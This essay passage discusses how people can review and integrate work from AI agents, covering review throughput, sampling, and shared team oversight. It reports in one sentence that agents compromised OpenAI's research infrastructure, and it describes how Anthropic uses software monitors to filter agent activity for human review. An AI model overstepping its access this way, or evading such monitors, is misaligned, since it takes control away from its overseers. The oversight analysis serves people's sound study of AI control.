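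Help with checking the pieces makes much less difference when the pieces affect one another. If an AI reviewer cut the time to check each piece from ten minutes to two, one person's limit would rise from 36 to 180 for independent pieces, but only from 18 to 30 if each piece affected four others, and from 10 to 12 if every piece affected every other. In the last two cases, most of the remaining time goes on interfaces, so the person would gain more by dividing the problem into pieces with fewer interfaces.

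The person could also check only a sample. If they checked 18 of the 64 pieces at random, they would find about 28 percent of the faulty ones. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate average quality, as the Stanford team did for the human genome, where one wrong base seldom matters. It would have been a poor way to check the joints between the collider's magnets, where a single bad joint could stop the machine.

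People may well fall behind on reviews before they run out of time to do them. By April 2026, an active developer at the company with the doubling target was writing about 44 pull requests a month, or two per working day. If everyone reviewed as many as they wrote, at 20 minutes each, reviewing would take 40 minutes a day. Yet the typical engineer wrote no more review comments than before, presumably because they had their own work to do or because a proper review takes longer than 20 minutes.

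### Keeping people in charge

Some people would have humans keep integrating the work even if that slowed it, because short, specified tasks leave agents less room to do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. People who have followed the work step by step should also find it easier to change the plan.

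But the person has to keep up. If they begin approving work they haven't read, they are an integrator in name only, and the short tasks no longer provide much safety. A company whose rivals let agents work unsupervised will be tempted to do the same.

Oppenheimer's reorganisation of Los Alamos in August 1944 supports part of the argument. The measurements that ruled out the plutonium gun were correct, so more checking of them would not have helped. Somebody had to see what they meant for the rest of the laboratory and know who could move to implosion. Oppenheimer learned this while relying on division and group leaders to check most of the work of over 2,000 people, rather than approving it one task at a time. A person who spends all day approving an agent's short tasks may have no time left to consider whether the plan is wrong. It would be better to protect some time for that, even if software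 has to check more of the pieces.

### Leaving it to the machines

Others expect AI systems to become better integrators than people, and human approval to become a formality. An agent can read dozens of reports in the time a person takes to read one, and the lead agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested caught their helpers' false results. AI systems are also getting better at checking research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a system has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. If AI becomes better at the whole job, requiring a slower and less accurate person to do it would make the results worse.

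The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that AI has reached this point, since the agents failed at the decision Oppenheimer got right. But people can lose the role before AI is ready to take it. The engineers who approved changes without comment hadn't first established that the automated reviewers were better than they were.

Software has taken over a large integration job before, when biologists used GigAssembler's order for the genome without redoing it by hand. But Kent had written the program's rules, so he could explain why it had joined two pieces, and the finished sequence later showed where the draft was wrong. It is harder to find out why a lead agent combined pieces as it did, and most projects never get a more accurate version to check against. The genome project suggests that people can hand over integration fairly safely if they have an independent way to test the whole. They might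 have one for a ported program with good tests, but they are much less likely to have one for advice about a merger.

People would also have little chance of noticing if the AI integrators went wrong. Anthropic already relies on software to watch about 30,000 agents at a time. Each week the software flags roughly 100,000 records of their work for further review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The software looks for dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, but a human integrator who saw only what other AI systems had selected would depend on them in the same way.

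### Sharing the job

The remaining possibility is to spread integration over a team whose members each understand some of their neighbours' work. Suppose the 64 pieces a day form an eight-by-eight square in which each piece touches only the ones beside it, which gives 112 interfaces. Four people could each take a four-by-four block, with 16 pieces and 24 interfaces inside it, which takes 280 minutes. People are most likely to miss something at the 16 interfaces between blocks, so the people on both sides could check each one. That adds 40 minutes per person, for a total of 320 out of 360. If every piece affected every other, there would be 2,016 interfaces, and the team would need about 30 members instead of four.

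ATLAS is the obvious precedent for this approach, but its physicists built up their interlaced knowledge over years of argument, and the project moved at their pace. A team that receives 64 new pieces every day has to learn much faster, and without rival designs its members have less reason to study each other's work.

AI may also remove some of the chances people had to learn from one another. Code review spreads knowledge among engineers as well as catching faults, as He and colleagues point out, and a silent approval teaches the author nothing. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Traffic also fell on a main internal channel where researchers asked other teams for technical help. OpenAI counts this as progress because agents now solve many of these problems, and it probably saves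 everyone a lot of time. But when researchers ask an agent instead of another team, they don't find out what that team is working on, and the team doesn't hear about their problem.

Teams that want overlapping knowledge will therefore probably have to set time aside for it. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside output targets, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. A team could, for example, let software approve changes within one person's block but require a neighbour's written comment on any change that crosses into that neighbour's block.
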